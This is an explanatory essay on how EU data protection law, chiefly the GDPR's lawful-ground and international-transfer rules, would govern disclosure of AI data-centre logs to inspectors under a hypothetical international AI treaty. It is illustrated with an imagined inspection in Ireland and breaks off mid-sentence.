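# Data protection law and the inspection of AI training and inference logs

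## What AI inspectors would ask to see

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use and share information about people, and international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) could conflict with it. States that agree to limit how they train or use powerful AI systems will want to check compliance, and one way is to send inspectors to the data centres where the computing happens. The records there show what the machines have been doing, but they can also show what people asked a chatbot, which companies rent computers and what those companies store on them. Whether a company may lawfully hand such records to foreign inspectors depends mainly on three bodies of law: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the US statutes on the privacy of electronic communications, and China's data laws.

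No AI inspection treaty exists as of December 2026, and the nearest commitments are weaker. Reuters reported that month that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under a voluntary accord with the White House. Those auditors would be hired by the companies, whereas treaty inspectors would be foreign officials reading the companies' logs. On November 30, the office of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, but the compact is still only a proposal. Details of what inspectors would ask to see therefore have to come from research papers, most of them from 2024 and 2025.

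### Why states would want inspections

Suppose a group of states agrees that developers must test their most capable models for how much they would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and must hold back any model whose risks look unmanageable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules of this sort. A state that obeys while its rivals cheat falls behind them and is still exposed to the danger from their models, so few governments would sign without a way to catch cheats. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. It cites the late Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made possible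 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways of detecting violations. Five don't need the suspect state's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three depend on access to data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and two depend on features of the chips. Inspectors visiting a developer might interview staff, audit the record of a training run and perhaps review code. Wasil and colleagues warn that governments may find such visits intrusive on grounds of privacy and sovereignty. Harack and colleagues nevertheless see little alternative to cooperation, because spying is unlikely to give one state reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in another's data centres.

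Baker and colleagues propose that inspection start with a declaration. They adapt this from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Organisations that own or use thousands of high-end AI chips would report what they did with them. An Inspectorate, either an international organisation or a team of officials from member states, would then check that the declaration is correct and complete. The core declaration would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, training data and usage data. Baker and colleagues define usage data as prompts and the outputs they produce, so the declaration would include users' conversations.

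### What the instruments would record

Electricity meters reveal the least about people. Analysts can use a data centre's power draw to estimate how much computing its chips did. Baker and colleagues propose comparing that estimate with the work the company has declared. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, little computing is left over for a secret training run. A few standard meters may cover a whole building, but measuring each chip precisely might require thousands of devices, each fitted between a chip and its power supply. Inspectors would read the devices on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

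But inspectors who rely on power readings may be easy to fool. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a state could disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model by accepting a slowdown of, say, 20 per cent, which it could easily tolerate. They propose letting an inspector temporarily read the code while the meters run, to provide a trustworthy baseline for later readings. They acknowledge that this access brings back the privacy risk that the meters avoided.

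A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between machines. The sample has to be small because, at the speeds of AI hardware, a single tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, Baker and colleagues calculate. If the machines are answering users, the sample can include prompts and replies. Encryption would make the sample useless to an inspector, so the company could disclose its keys to a limited set of chips under its own supervision, or do without Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that shields data during processing, in normal operation. Customers might well object to losing that protection, though Baker and colleagues add that the taps could also strengthen encryption between servers.

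Re-running declared work requires the most access to data, because it can't be done without the original data. Developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them on trusted machines and checks whether the result approximately matches the second checkpoint. For a model already in use, the inspector picks prompts at random from the log, feeds them to the declared model and compares its answers with the logged ones.

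The test can also require prompts from people whose conversations were not sampled. Mixture-of-experts models send each prompt to one or more of several specialised parts, and the choice may depend on which other prompts the machine processes at the same time, in the same batch. To get the same answer twice, Baker and colleagues propose repeating the entire batch, including other users' prompts.

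AI chips also do other work, such as physics simulations and screening possible drugs. Baker and colleagues write in an appendix that the company could move such a job to ordinary chips, or do it with a neural network so that the AI checks apply. Failing that, the Inspectorate could re-run samples of the job, or classify it as non-AI from its code or from the way data move through the machines. For jobs that are not sensitive, Baker and colleagues would allow methods with no confidentiality protection. Somebody has to decide which jobs those are, and the customer who rented the machines may disagree with the cloud provider. Scher and Thiergart would avoid the problem by building AI data centres apart from others, so that watching them closely would intrude less on privacy.

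### Why use is harder to check than training

Harack and colleagues call the complete record of one exchange with a model an inference transcript. A minimal version holds the input, the output, some metadata and a fingerprint that identifies the model. They expect inspectors to need much more private information to check rules on how people use models than rules on how companies build them. Even a little use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors may have to examine a large share of all use. The same request to find flaws in a piece of software may be fine from a security tester and misuse from a criminal, so to tell the two apart, an inspector will also need to know who sent it.

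Because the logs are too large to check in full, the Inspectorate would check a sample. The company would first hand over a short cryptographic string computed from its log, which would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The Inspectorate would choose which exchanges to check only after receiving the string, so the company could not clean up the sample in advance.

None of these proposals would have inspectors routinely read chat logs. Baker and colleagues want the tests to run on hardware that outputs little more than a verdict, and Harack and colleagues would build a neutral data centre for them. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of training records as "highly private" and would keep it encrypted except in a facility both sides trust.

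People could still end up reading the records. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of development. They pointed out that inspectors could read the code on the chips instead, though this would weaken privacy and security. An ambiguous test result could also lead to human review. Baker and colleagues describe an escalation in which the tests reveal more than a yes or no, then more people read the company's declarations, and finally the inspectors read its code. Even a few kilobytes of test output could leak small amounts of training or usage data. Any legal analysis therefore has to cover disclosure to human readers, even if the treaty's drafters hope to avoid it.

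### Keeping the logs in the first place

Inspectors can only examine logs that companies have kept, a problem Baker and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Re-running requires companies to store training data or prompts, which might include individuals' medical data or a state's classified intelligence, and they concede that storage alone "might be in tension with current data protection regulations". Developers already have reasons to keep training data, such as debugging and repeated runs. Those reasons apply less strongly to prompts, and some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let customers opt for zero data retention. Money is hardly an obstacle, since storing the prompts would add something like 0.01 per cent to the cost of answering them.

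The appendix offers five ways to reduce the exposure:

- Owners of small amounts of data could simply vouch for it, without further checks.
- Larger organisations could keep their own logs and submit them on request.
- Companies could keep the data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if no discrepancy turns up.
- They could encrypt the data, or store it in the owner's own jurisdiction.
- They could keep only a small sample, which the Inspectorate would choose blind from hashes (short codes computed from each record that do not display its contents).

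These measures would help, but some would create other problems. The exemption would spare small owners' prompts from inspection, but the Inspectorate would need to check the identities of some owners to confirm that they really are small, which would expose their names. A short storage period may also conflict with the delays that some states want. Harack and colleagues expect that, for security reasons, some states will accept checks on their use of AI only after an agreed delay. If inspectors had to wait three months to open a log, the company could not delete it after three days.

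### Four classes of record

Sorting these records requires a few legal terms. Under the GDPR, personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name or an account number that someone can trace to a person. Facts about a company are not personal data by themselves, but its IT manager's name and email address are. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. One company can be a controller for some data and a processor for other data. US communications law distinguishes content (what someone communicates) from non-content records (facts about the communication, such as the account, time and size).

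Class 1 consists of power readings, chip counts and chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). The cloud provider holds these records because it runs the building. They describe machines and seldom contain personal data, but there are exceptions. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of chip owners, and an owner can be an individual. A usage record can also reveal something about a person, for example that a freelancer's rented chip was busy until 3 a.m. every night.

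Class 2 covers customer identities and job sizes. The cloud provider has these records for everyone who rents its machines, and the AI developer has them for everyone who uses its models. Most of a cloud provider's entries may name companies, but business accounts still include contact names, email addresses and login times. A firm that keeps such records for its own billing and security is normally their controller. The records are all non-content data, but some of the rules that Harack and colleagues discuss cannot work unless someone uses such data to track individual users. Examples are a cap on how much computing any one actor may use to answer queries and a restriction of sensitive queries to approved users.

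Class 3 is the code and training data of one run, including the checkpoints that an inspector needs to repeat part of it. The developer controls this material, though it is usually stored on the cloud provider's machines. The code contains little about people beyond the occasional programmer's name, but the training data contain much more, since text from the web names many individuals and some developers also train on their users' conversations. Class 3 also includes customer workloads, meaning the code and data that a cloud customer runs on rented machines, when inspectors want to confirm what those machines did. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' files, the hospital is the controller and the cloud provider is its processor.

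Class 4 is the content of conversations, meaning prompts and outputs. It includes whatever users chose to type, such as details of illnesses, debts and quarrels with named colleagues. Many of the people described have never used the service. Deleting the user's name from the log does not remove these details. For a chatbot that the developer offers to the public, the developer is normally the controller. If another firm has built the model into its own product, that firm is normally the controller and the developer is its processor. If the developer has agreed to zero retention, the firm may hold the only copy of the prompts and outputs.

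### An inspection in Ireland

In an imaginary case, a US cloud company runs a data centre in Ireland. It rents machines there to 400 business customers with their own workloads and to an AI developer, which uses its machines to train models and answer users. Inspectors arrive under a new AI treaty and request records from all four classes. Some of the inspectors are officials of a state that is a rival of the US.

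| Class | What the inspectors request | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power readings, chip counts and chip-hours for the site | Cloud company |
| 2 | The identities of the developer and the 400 business customers, with the size of each job | Cloud company |
| 3 | The code, training data and checkpoints of one training run | Developer, on the cloud company's machines |
| 4 | 10,000 conversations, sampled at random from the developer's inference log | Developer, on the cloud company's machines; some business customers keep their own copies |

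The inference log contains both chats by members of the public and requests from firms that have built the model into their products. The sample of 400 includes some of each, so the developer is the controller for part of the sample and the processor for the rest.

If the developer were secretly using an undeclared model for one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of ten thousand conversations would almost certainly include an example. But a kind of misuse that occurs once in a million conversations would turn up in only about one such sample in a hundred. Inspectors who worry more about weapons than about undeclared models will therefore have a reason to come back and ask for more conversations.

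Every class of record is more delicate to share because some of the inspectors are officials from the rival state. A list of 400 companies with the size of their computing jobs is useful commercial intelligence even if it names no living person, and the prompts of a ministry or a defence supplier could be worth more. Baker and colleagues observe that an inspected party may more easily trust a third-party body not to steal information, but that such a body may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. They suggest a middle course, such as a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The states in the Irish case have not taken this course.

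## Grounds for disclosing logs under the GDPR

A company that wants to hand personal data to a foreign body must pass two tests under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). It needs a lawful reason to disclose the data, and it must also meet separate rules on sending data abroad. In *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains how to apply both tests to requests from the authorities of non-EU countries. The guidelines therefore fit a team of foreign officials better than an international organisation, but this hardly matters for the first test, because the lawful reasons in Article 6 are the same for every recipient.

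According to the EDPB, a request from a foreign authority is not in itself a lawful ground for disclosure. Even if the inspectors in the Irish case presented a genuine letter under the treaty, the companies would still need a ground in the GDPR before showing them any personal data.

### Who and what the GDPR covers

The GDPR clearly covers the cloud company, which runs a data centre in Ireland, because Article 3 applies to the activities of a company's establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. The AI developer may have no European office, but Article 3 also covers foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. Inspecting logs at a data centre in Texas instead would not avoid the GDPR if those logs included chats by people in France.

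Two exclusions in Article 2(2) of the GDPR may be relevant to an AI treaty, because the treaty would be about security. The first covers activities outside the scope of EU law, and the GDPR's preamble gives national security as an example. The second covers what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Because it refers only to member states, it might cover Irish officials who accompany the inspectors, but probably not the developer, which is a private company.

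*Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to pass communications data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that EU law applied because the companies had to process the data, even though the agencies wanted it for national security. The Court was interpreting the ePrivacy Directive, a separate law on electronic communications, but the same reasoning very probably holds for the GDPR. Article 23 of the GDPR lets states restrict people's data rights to safeguard national security, which would make little sense if every disclosure for national security were already exempt.

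The judgment also bears on how much data inspectors may request. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), national law may not require providers to transmit traffic and location data generally and indiscriminately, even to protect national security. As an exception, a state facing a serious threat may order companies to keep such data for a limited time. A treaty that required every inference log to be sent to the Inspectorate would face a stronger form of the same objection, because the logs record what people wrote as well as when they wrote it.

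Some of these rules may change. On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their position on amending the GDPR, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, so its version would not change which logs the GDPR covers.

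### The six grounds in Article 6

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful grounds for processing personal data, and a company needs at least one to disclose logs. Consent is a poor fit. People must give it freely and may withdraw it at any time, and the EDPB considers it usually inappropriate where a request involves the exercise of official powers. Relying on consent would also undermine the inspection, because people misusing the model would be the most likely to refuse and the sample would no longer be random. A user also cannot consent on behalf of other people he mentions, such as a colleague whose drinking problem he has described to the chatbot.

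The contract ground covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. A chatbot user's contract is for answers, which the developer can supply without showing logs to inspectors. The EDPB considers that the ground's wording alone excludes it for requests from foreign authorities.

For the vital interests ground, the EDPB has in mind specific, established situations, such as a request for data about an abducted child. When a company discloses one person's data to protect someone else, it should in principle use this ground only where it manifestly has no other. A random audit, even under a treaty on weapons of mass destruction, starts with no known victim or danger. If the developer came across a conversation in which someone was planning an attack, it might well be able to disclose that conversation on this ground, but the other 9,999 in a sample of 10,000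 would need a different ground.

The remaining grounds are legitimate interests, legal obligation and public task. Under the first, a company may process data for its own or someone else's legitimate interests unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The developer might argue that it needs to stay on good terms with the treaty's members, or that the public has an interest in detecting violations. The EDPB accepts this ground for disclosures to foreign authorities only in exceptional circumstances. The company has to consider the scope of the request, the nature of the data, the safeguards in the receiving country and what users would reasonably expect. The balance could favour disclosing a list of business contacts, but it is hard to see how it could favour disclosing 10,000 private conversations when some of the readers work for a rival government. The EDPB has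 already concluded, in one law enforcement setting, that people's rights would override a company's interest in avoiding penalties for refusing a foreign request.

Legitimate interests are also unlikely to justify keeping logs for inspectors. The EDPB cites a 2023 CJEU judgment in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, and concludes from it that a private company cannot rely on legitimate interests to store data preventively for law enforcement when the storage is unrelated to its own business. Treaty inspectors are not police, but the reasoning seems to apply to them too. A developer that would otherwise delete its prompts after a few days would need a law requiring it to keep them.

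Legal obligation is the most promising ground. Article 6(3) of the GDPR requires the obligation to come from EU law or from the law of a member state to which the controller is subject. A US statute or a Chinese order does not count, even if the penalty for ignoring it is heavy. Otherwise any government could authorise itself to collect Europeans' data by passing a law. The law must also pursue an objective of public interest and be proportionate to it, and European courts can enforce those conditions against their own legislatures but not foreign ones.

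A treaty can supply the legal obligation that serves as the ground for disclosure. The EDPB regards legal obligation as the appropriate ground if an agreement allows foreign authorities to make direct requests to private companies in the EU and refusal has legal consequences. Many treaties only arrange cooperation between governments, and under those a company should generally refer the foreign authority to its counterpart in the company's own country. An agreement may also be too vague to meet Article 6(3). If the states had merely promised each other to permit verification, the treaty might bind Ireland without obliging the developer to do anything. If Ireland joined in its own right, it would have to legislate in any case, because its constitution makes a treaty part of domestic law only if parliament decides that it should be.

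The public task ground suits cases where European or national law permits companies to cooperate with inspectors but does not compel them. The EDPB's guidelines of June 2025 give the example of a protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, which was not yet in force at the time. Like legal obligation, this ground must have a basis in EU or member state law under Article 6(3). Its drawback for inspectors is that Article 21 lets people object to processing based on public task or legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Users have no such right when a company is meeting a legal obligation.

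For most of the records that matter, the companies need a European or Irish law as their ground for disclosure. Without one, they must rely on legitimate interests, and they will probably fail the balancing test for anything sensitive.

### Limits on what a law can order

A law of this kind would also solve most of the problem of purpose. Companies must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. People type prompts to get answers, and checking compliance with a treaty is a different purpose. Article 6(4) allows the change if it is based on an EU or national law that is a necessary and proportionate way to safeguard certain public objectives, including national and public security. Without such a law, the company has to judge compatibility itself, considering the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which it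 collected the data, how sensitive they are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Disclosure might pass this test for billing records but probably not for intimate chats.

Even an authority with a clear legal power to request data is limited in what it can ask for. In the CJEU's *‘SS’ SIA v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022), Latvia's tax authority had asked an online advertising company for information about cars offered for sale on its site. The law journal eucrim reported in *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests* that the GDPR does not in principle prevent such requests, but that the authority may ask only for data necessary for its specific purpose, and for no longer a period than is strictly necessary. The Danish law firm Horten adds in *EU judgment tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls* that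 the authority may not collect data in a general and undifferentiated way, even where tax legislation authorises the request. The company must also check that the request meets these limits, because businesses that hand over data without looking into the request risk breaking the GDPR themselves, as the law firm Eubelius warned in *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022).

This would limit the request for 10,000 conversations. If the Inspectorate wants a 95 per cent chance of catching an undeclared model that answers one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of about 3,000 is enough, and it would have to explain why it needed the other 7,000. To have the same chance of catching misuse that occurs once in a million conversations, it would need a sample of about three million, which begins to look like the general collection that the Court ruled out. Random sampling is therefore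 much easier to defend as a check on which model a developer is running than as a search for rare misuse. The Inspectorate would also have to show that it could not use power readings or a re-run by machine to answer its question with less personal data.

Chats raise a further difficulty because they can contain sensitive data. Article 9 prohibits the processing of data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, and of data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A ground under Article 6 does not lift the ban by itself, and Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. A sample of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly include some that mention symptoms, marriages or votes, and nobody can tell which ones are sensitive until a person or a program has read them. In practice, the developer therefore needs an exception that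 covers the whole sample.

The most suitable exception is for substantial public interest. It requires an EU or national law that is proportionate, respects the essence of the right to data protection and contains specific safeguards. Another exception covers public health, including protection against serious cross-border threats to health. It might suit inspections aimed at engineered pathogens, but is unlikely to suit those aimed at cyberattacks. A third exception applies to data that people have manifestly made public themselves, such as their public posts. This covers some training data taken from the web, but not what other people have written about someone. Article 10 separately restricts data about criminal convictions, which a company may process only under official control or where a law with safeguards authorises it.

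A developer must also tell users who will receive their data, at least by category, and must inform them before using the data for a new purpose. A sentence about treaty inspectors in the privacy notice would cover much of this, and would reveal little to anyone violating the treaty that the treaty had not already made public. People who are only mentioned in a chat are harder to inform. When a company did not obtain data from the person concerned, Article 14 removes the duty to inform them if doing so would take disproportionate effort, or if an EU or national law expressly provides for the disclosure and protects their interests.

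Where secrecy is essential, a state can use Article 23 of the GDPR to restrict the rights to notice, access and objection. The permitted aims include national security, defence and public security, as well as inspection functions connected with official authority in those fields. The restricting law must specify, among other things, the categories of data, the safeguards against abuse and the storage periods. Parliament could let the developer stay silent about an inspection, but the disclosure would still need a ground under Article 6 and any exception required under Article 9.

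### What the cloud company may hand over

The cloud company is only a processor for its customers' workloads. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which a processor handles personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. The processor must then tell the customer before it acts, unless the law forbids this on important grounds of public interest. The EDPB takes the same approach to foreign requests, where the processor informs the controller without undue delay and should follow the controller's instructions. If the cloud company decided for itself to give inspectors a hospital's patient files, it would count as the controller for that disclosure under Article 28 and would need its own ground under Article 6.

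Telling customers could tip off a customer who is breaking the treaty. The cryptographic string that the Inspectorate receives beforehand would expose any altered records, but that customer could still stop the work or move it elsewhere before the next visit.

Cloud providers turn these duties into detailed contractual promises. In the April edition of its data protection addendum, Microsoft (2025) promises not to disclose customers' data except as the customer directs, as the addendum describes or as the law requires. If the police ask for data, Microsoft will try to refer them to the customer, and if it has to comply, it will notify the customer unless the law prohibits this. Treaty inspectors are not police, so their requests would come under the clause on other third parties, in which Microsoft promises to notify the customer promptly and to reject the request unless the law requires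 it to comply. Microsoft (2026) issued the latest edition of the addendum in November 2026.

Microsoft's April terms also rule out giving any third party "blanket, or unfettered access" or the platform encryption keys that secure customers' data. The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose could conflict with these terms, because a company would disclose the keys to some of its chips. Either engineers would have to design the taps to comply with the terms, or Microsoft would have to renegotiate its contracts.

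Amazon's cloud business makes similar commitments to customers of its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service run by staff in the EU. Under AWS (2025), the company will make every reasonable effort to redirect a government's request to the customer. It will also notify the customer where the law allows, challenge requests that are overbroad or conflict with EU law, and disclose only the minimum if the challenge fails. AWS's *Protecting data is our ongoing commitment to European customers* contains a comparable commitment to challenge overbroad law enforcement requests across its wider European business. These contracts refer to law enforcement, government bodies and legal requirements, and it isn't obvious that an order from an international Inspectorate would qualify, so an order from an Irish authority under Irish law would be much safer for everyone.

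The cloud company may also be unable to read what it holds. Customers can encrypt stored data themselves, and if they alone hold the keys, the company can give inspectors only encrypted files, so the inspectors would have to go to the customer. AWS states that its staff outside the EU have no technical means of reading customers' content in the Sovereign Cloud, but the statement doesn't cover staff inside the EU, who operate the systems.

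Governments rarely obtain business customers' content from cloud companies today. Microsoft had to disclose content in response to 45 of the 190 requests it received about enterprise customers in the second half of 2025. None of these disclosures involved content that a commercial, public sector or educational customer kept on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft received far more law enforcement requests about consumer accounts, 27,412 in the same six months, and rejected about a fifth of them. Inspectors who wanted to examine the workloads of 400 business customers would be asking for something that no government obtained from Azure in that period.

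### Results for the four classes of record

In the Irish case, most of Class 1 can go to the inspectors without a ground under Article 6. If an individual rents chips in her own name, the cloud company could aggregate her figures with other customers'.

For Class 2, the cloud company should remove contact names and email addresses before it hands over the customer list. The remaining list falls largely outside the GDPR, though sole traders would still count as people. Confidentiality clauses could still prevent disclosure. Microsoft's addendum, for instance, treats a customer's confidential information much like its personal data. If the inspectors insist on named contacts, legitimate interests might just be enough as a legal basis, but a law would be far more reliable.

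The code in Class 3 seldom raises a problem once programmers' names are removed, but the training data do. To disclose the training data, the developer would need an EU or Irish law that satisfies both Article 6 and Article 9. It should supply only the data used in the stretch of training between two checkpoints that the inspectors want to repeat. The cloud company should refer requests for Class 3 material to the developer, and requests for a hospital's workload to the hospital.

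The 10,000 conversations in Class 4 need the most preparation. The developer would have to separate its own users' chats from those it processes for other firms. It must normally notify each firm and wait for instructions, unless the law orders disclosure. The developer has no realistic ground for disclosing either group to human readers without an EU or Irish law. If such a law named the purpose, limited the sample and protected sensitive data, the developer could pass the first test, but it would still have to satisfy the rules on transfers before any conversation reached a foreign official.

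## European limits on sending data to foreign or international bodies

Even if an Irish law orders the developer to disclose its logs to treaty inspectors, the companies must still pass the second test, in Chapter V of the GDPR (Articles 44 to 50). The chapter is meant to stop people losing the GDPR's protection when their data are sent to someone European regulators and courts cannot easily reach. Article 44 applies the same conditions to onward transfers, so Chapter V also matters when the Inspectorate forwards a record to one of its founding governments.

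Unlawful transfers can lead to large fines. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company could not show that data viewed remotely by its staff in China was protected to a standard equivalent to the EU's.

### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) supply three criteria, and a disclosure is a transfer only if it meets all of them:

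1. The exporter is a controller or processor to which the GDPR applies for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends personal data to a different controller or processor, or makes the data available to it in some other way.
3. The recipient is in a non-EU country or is an international organisation.

The second criterion, making data available, covers much more than sending files. It includes granting access to an account, giving someone a password, accepting a request for remote access, and displaying data on a screen to someone outside the EU. It is less clear how the rule treats foreign officials who look at a screen in Ireland.

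An international organisation meets the third criterion wherever it has its offices. The European Patent Organisation, which grants patents for 39 countries, has its headquarters in Munich and includes every EU member state, yet companies in the EU that send it personal data are making transfers. The same would be true of an AI Inspectorate with an office in Dublin. Article 4(26) of the GDPR counts any body that two or more countries set up by agreement as an international organisation. Even a joint team of officials might qualify if the treaty gave it a separate existence. Otherwise each official would receive the data for her own government, so showing a record to a Dutch inspector would not be a transfer, but sending it to her American colleague's office would be.

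Some disclosures fall outside Chapter V of the GDPR. A user who sends inspectors his own chats is not an exporter. If the developer gives its logs to an Irish authority, the recipient is in the EU, so the transfer happens only when that authority sends them to a foreign or international body.

If the GDPR covers French users' chats in a Texas data centre, its Chapter V rules on international transfers also apply to them. The EDPB explains that these rules apply even when the recipient is in the same non-EU country as the developer, so taking copies of the chats to an inspectors' office in Washington would be a transfer under European law.

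The rules also apply to a cloud company that acts only as a processor. In one of the EDPB's examples, a Danish company stores its data with the EU subsidiary of a foreign group. Storing the data there is not a transfer, but the subsidiary makes a transfer if it gives the data to a foreign authority. The EDPB expects customers to consider this risk before they hire a processor. An Irish hospital would therefore have to ask whether its cloud provider could refuse an inspector who had no valid order, and might choose another provider if the answer was vague.

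### Orders from foreign authorities

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a court or administrative authority outside the EU to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement between that country and the EU or a member state. The article is meant to protect people in Europe from laws that other countries apply outside their own borders. *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* interpret it as covering any official request from a foreign body, whatever the request is called and whatever its purpose, from banking supervision to the approval of medicines. That would easily include a request for data to verify compliance with an AI treaty.

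The agreement must also let foreign authorities approach companies directly. If it does not, the inspectors should generally go through the responsible Irish authority. A company that is unsure which kind of agreement applies can ask the justice ministry, the foreign ministry or its own regulator. The EDPB wrote in 2025 that it did not know of many international agreements that allow direct requests. An AI treaty would therefore have to allow them expressly, or name an authority in each state to collect the records.

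Article 48 is not itself a ground for transfer, so a company answering a valid order under a treaty still needs one of the grounds described below. A company may also answer a request that no agreement makes enforceable, if it has both a lawful ground under Article 6 and a ground for transfer.

A foreign government might try to avoid Article 48 by ordering the cloud company's US parent to get the records from its Irish subsidiary. The EDPB accepts that the article does not apply here, because the government is addressing a company on its own territory. But sending the records to the parent would still be a transfer, so the subsidiary would first have to satisfy Article 6 and the rest of Chapter V.

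Whether Article 48 covers the Inspectorate depends on what kind of body the treaty creates. The article refers to the authorities "of a third country", which the EDPB takes to mean public bodies in a non-EU country. It clearly covers an order from the officials of one non-EU state, but probably not one from an international organisation, because Articles 44, 45 and 46 mention international organisations alongside third countries and Article 48 does not. A mixed team is harder to classify, and a court might look at who issued the order.

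Article 48's omission of international organisations matters less than it seems, though one could argue that the article should cover them because their orders could also bypass European safeguards. An international organisation has only the powers its members give it, so one that Ireland had never joined could not compel an Irish data centre to do anything. If Ireland had joined, Irish legislation would have to impose the duty on the developer. In either case, the organisation would still be a recipient under the third criterion, and the companies would need a ground for transfer.

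### The patent organisation as a model

The simplest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision under Article 45. If the European Commission decides that a country or international organisation protects personal data well enough, companies can send data there without further authorisation. Whether a team of national officials can receive data on this ground depends on which countries they come from. China has no adequacy decision. The decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so a federal agency could not rely on it.

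An international organisation can obtain its own adequacy decision. The Commission adopted the first such decision on July 15, 2025, for the European Patent Organisation. *Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos* (2025), issued by the EU's justice commissioner and the patent office's president, announced it the same day.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (2025) assesses whether the patent organisation's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though its methods may differ. The Commission found that the organisation has binding data protection rules, with the same definitions of personal data and processing as the GDPR and similar limits on sensitive data. A data protection officer can audit its departments and enter any of its offices. A board of three outside experts reviews complaints, and no member may have worked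 for the organisation in the previous ten years.

Redress was harder, because international organisations are normally immune from lawsuits in national courts. The EDPB's *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) notes that this immunity is not absolute and that people must have a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. At the patent organisation, an outsider whose complaint fails can ask for arbitration. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration appoints an independent arbitrator, the award is binding, and the organisation pays the arbitrator's fees.

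The European Commission also examined what happens when governments ask the organisation for data. The organisation's president decides on requests from member states and may refuse them. If he agrees, the organisation must be able to show that disclosing the data is necessary and proportionate. Requests from other states must meet the organisation's own rules on transfers. The Commission must monitor these arrangements and review its decision at least every four years. It can suspend, amend or repeal the decision if protection declines or the organisation stops cooperating.

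The EDPB asked the Commission to explain in the draft which safeguards apply when the organisation shares data with its member states, and how its duty to cooperate with them fits with its immunity. The EDPB also noted that the board's opinions on complaints were not binding. They remain non-binding in the final decision, but the organisation must give written reasons for departing from one, and the complainant can then go to arbitration. The Commission apparently accepted non-binding opinions because the arbitration is binding.

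An AI Inspectorate could copy most of these institutions, but it would have trouble matching the patent organisation's membership. The Commission considered it important that all the organisation's members are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights and to the Council of Europe's data protection convention. The United States and China are parties to neither. The data also differ, because patent applicants supply names, addresses and telephone numbers, some of which the organisation has to publish, while chatbot users may describe their illnesses.

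The Inspectorate would also exist to report to its members, so any rule against sharing records with them would be harder to believe. It could report only its conclusions, such as that the logged answers came from the declared model, and withhold the conversations. That would probably improve its chances of an adequacy decision more than any other single measure. But states that suspect each other of cheating might not accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

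A decision would not come quickly either. The patent organisation, which had existed since 1977, adopted its data protection rules in June 2021, four years before the Commission's decision. The Commission examined the organisation's practice as well as its rules. A new Inspectorate would have no practice to examine, so it would need another ground for its first inspections.

### Safeguards in the treaty

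Without an adequacy decision, Article 46 allows a transfer if the parties provide appropriate safeguards. Companies often use the Commission's standard contractual clauses. An international Inspectorate would probably refuse to sign them, because they make the recipient answerable to a European regulator and European courts, which the Inspectorate's immunity would be meant to prevent.

A better option is Article 46(2)(a), which accepts a legally binding and enforceable instrument between public authorities or bodies. A treaty can be such an instrument. In its *Guidelines 2/2020*, the EDPB listed the minimum safeguards for transfers between public authorities in Europe and elsewhere. *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* apply the same list to agreements under which a foreign authority deals directly with a company. The safeguards can be in the treaty itself or in a separate binding instrument,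 and for AI inspections they might look like this:

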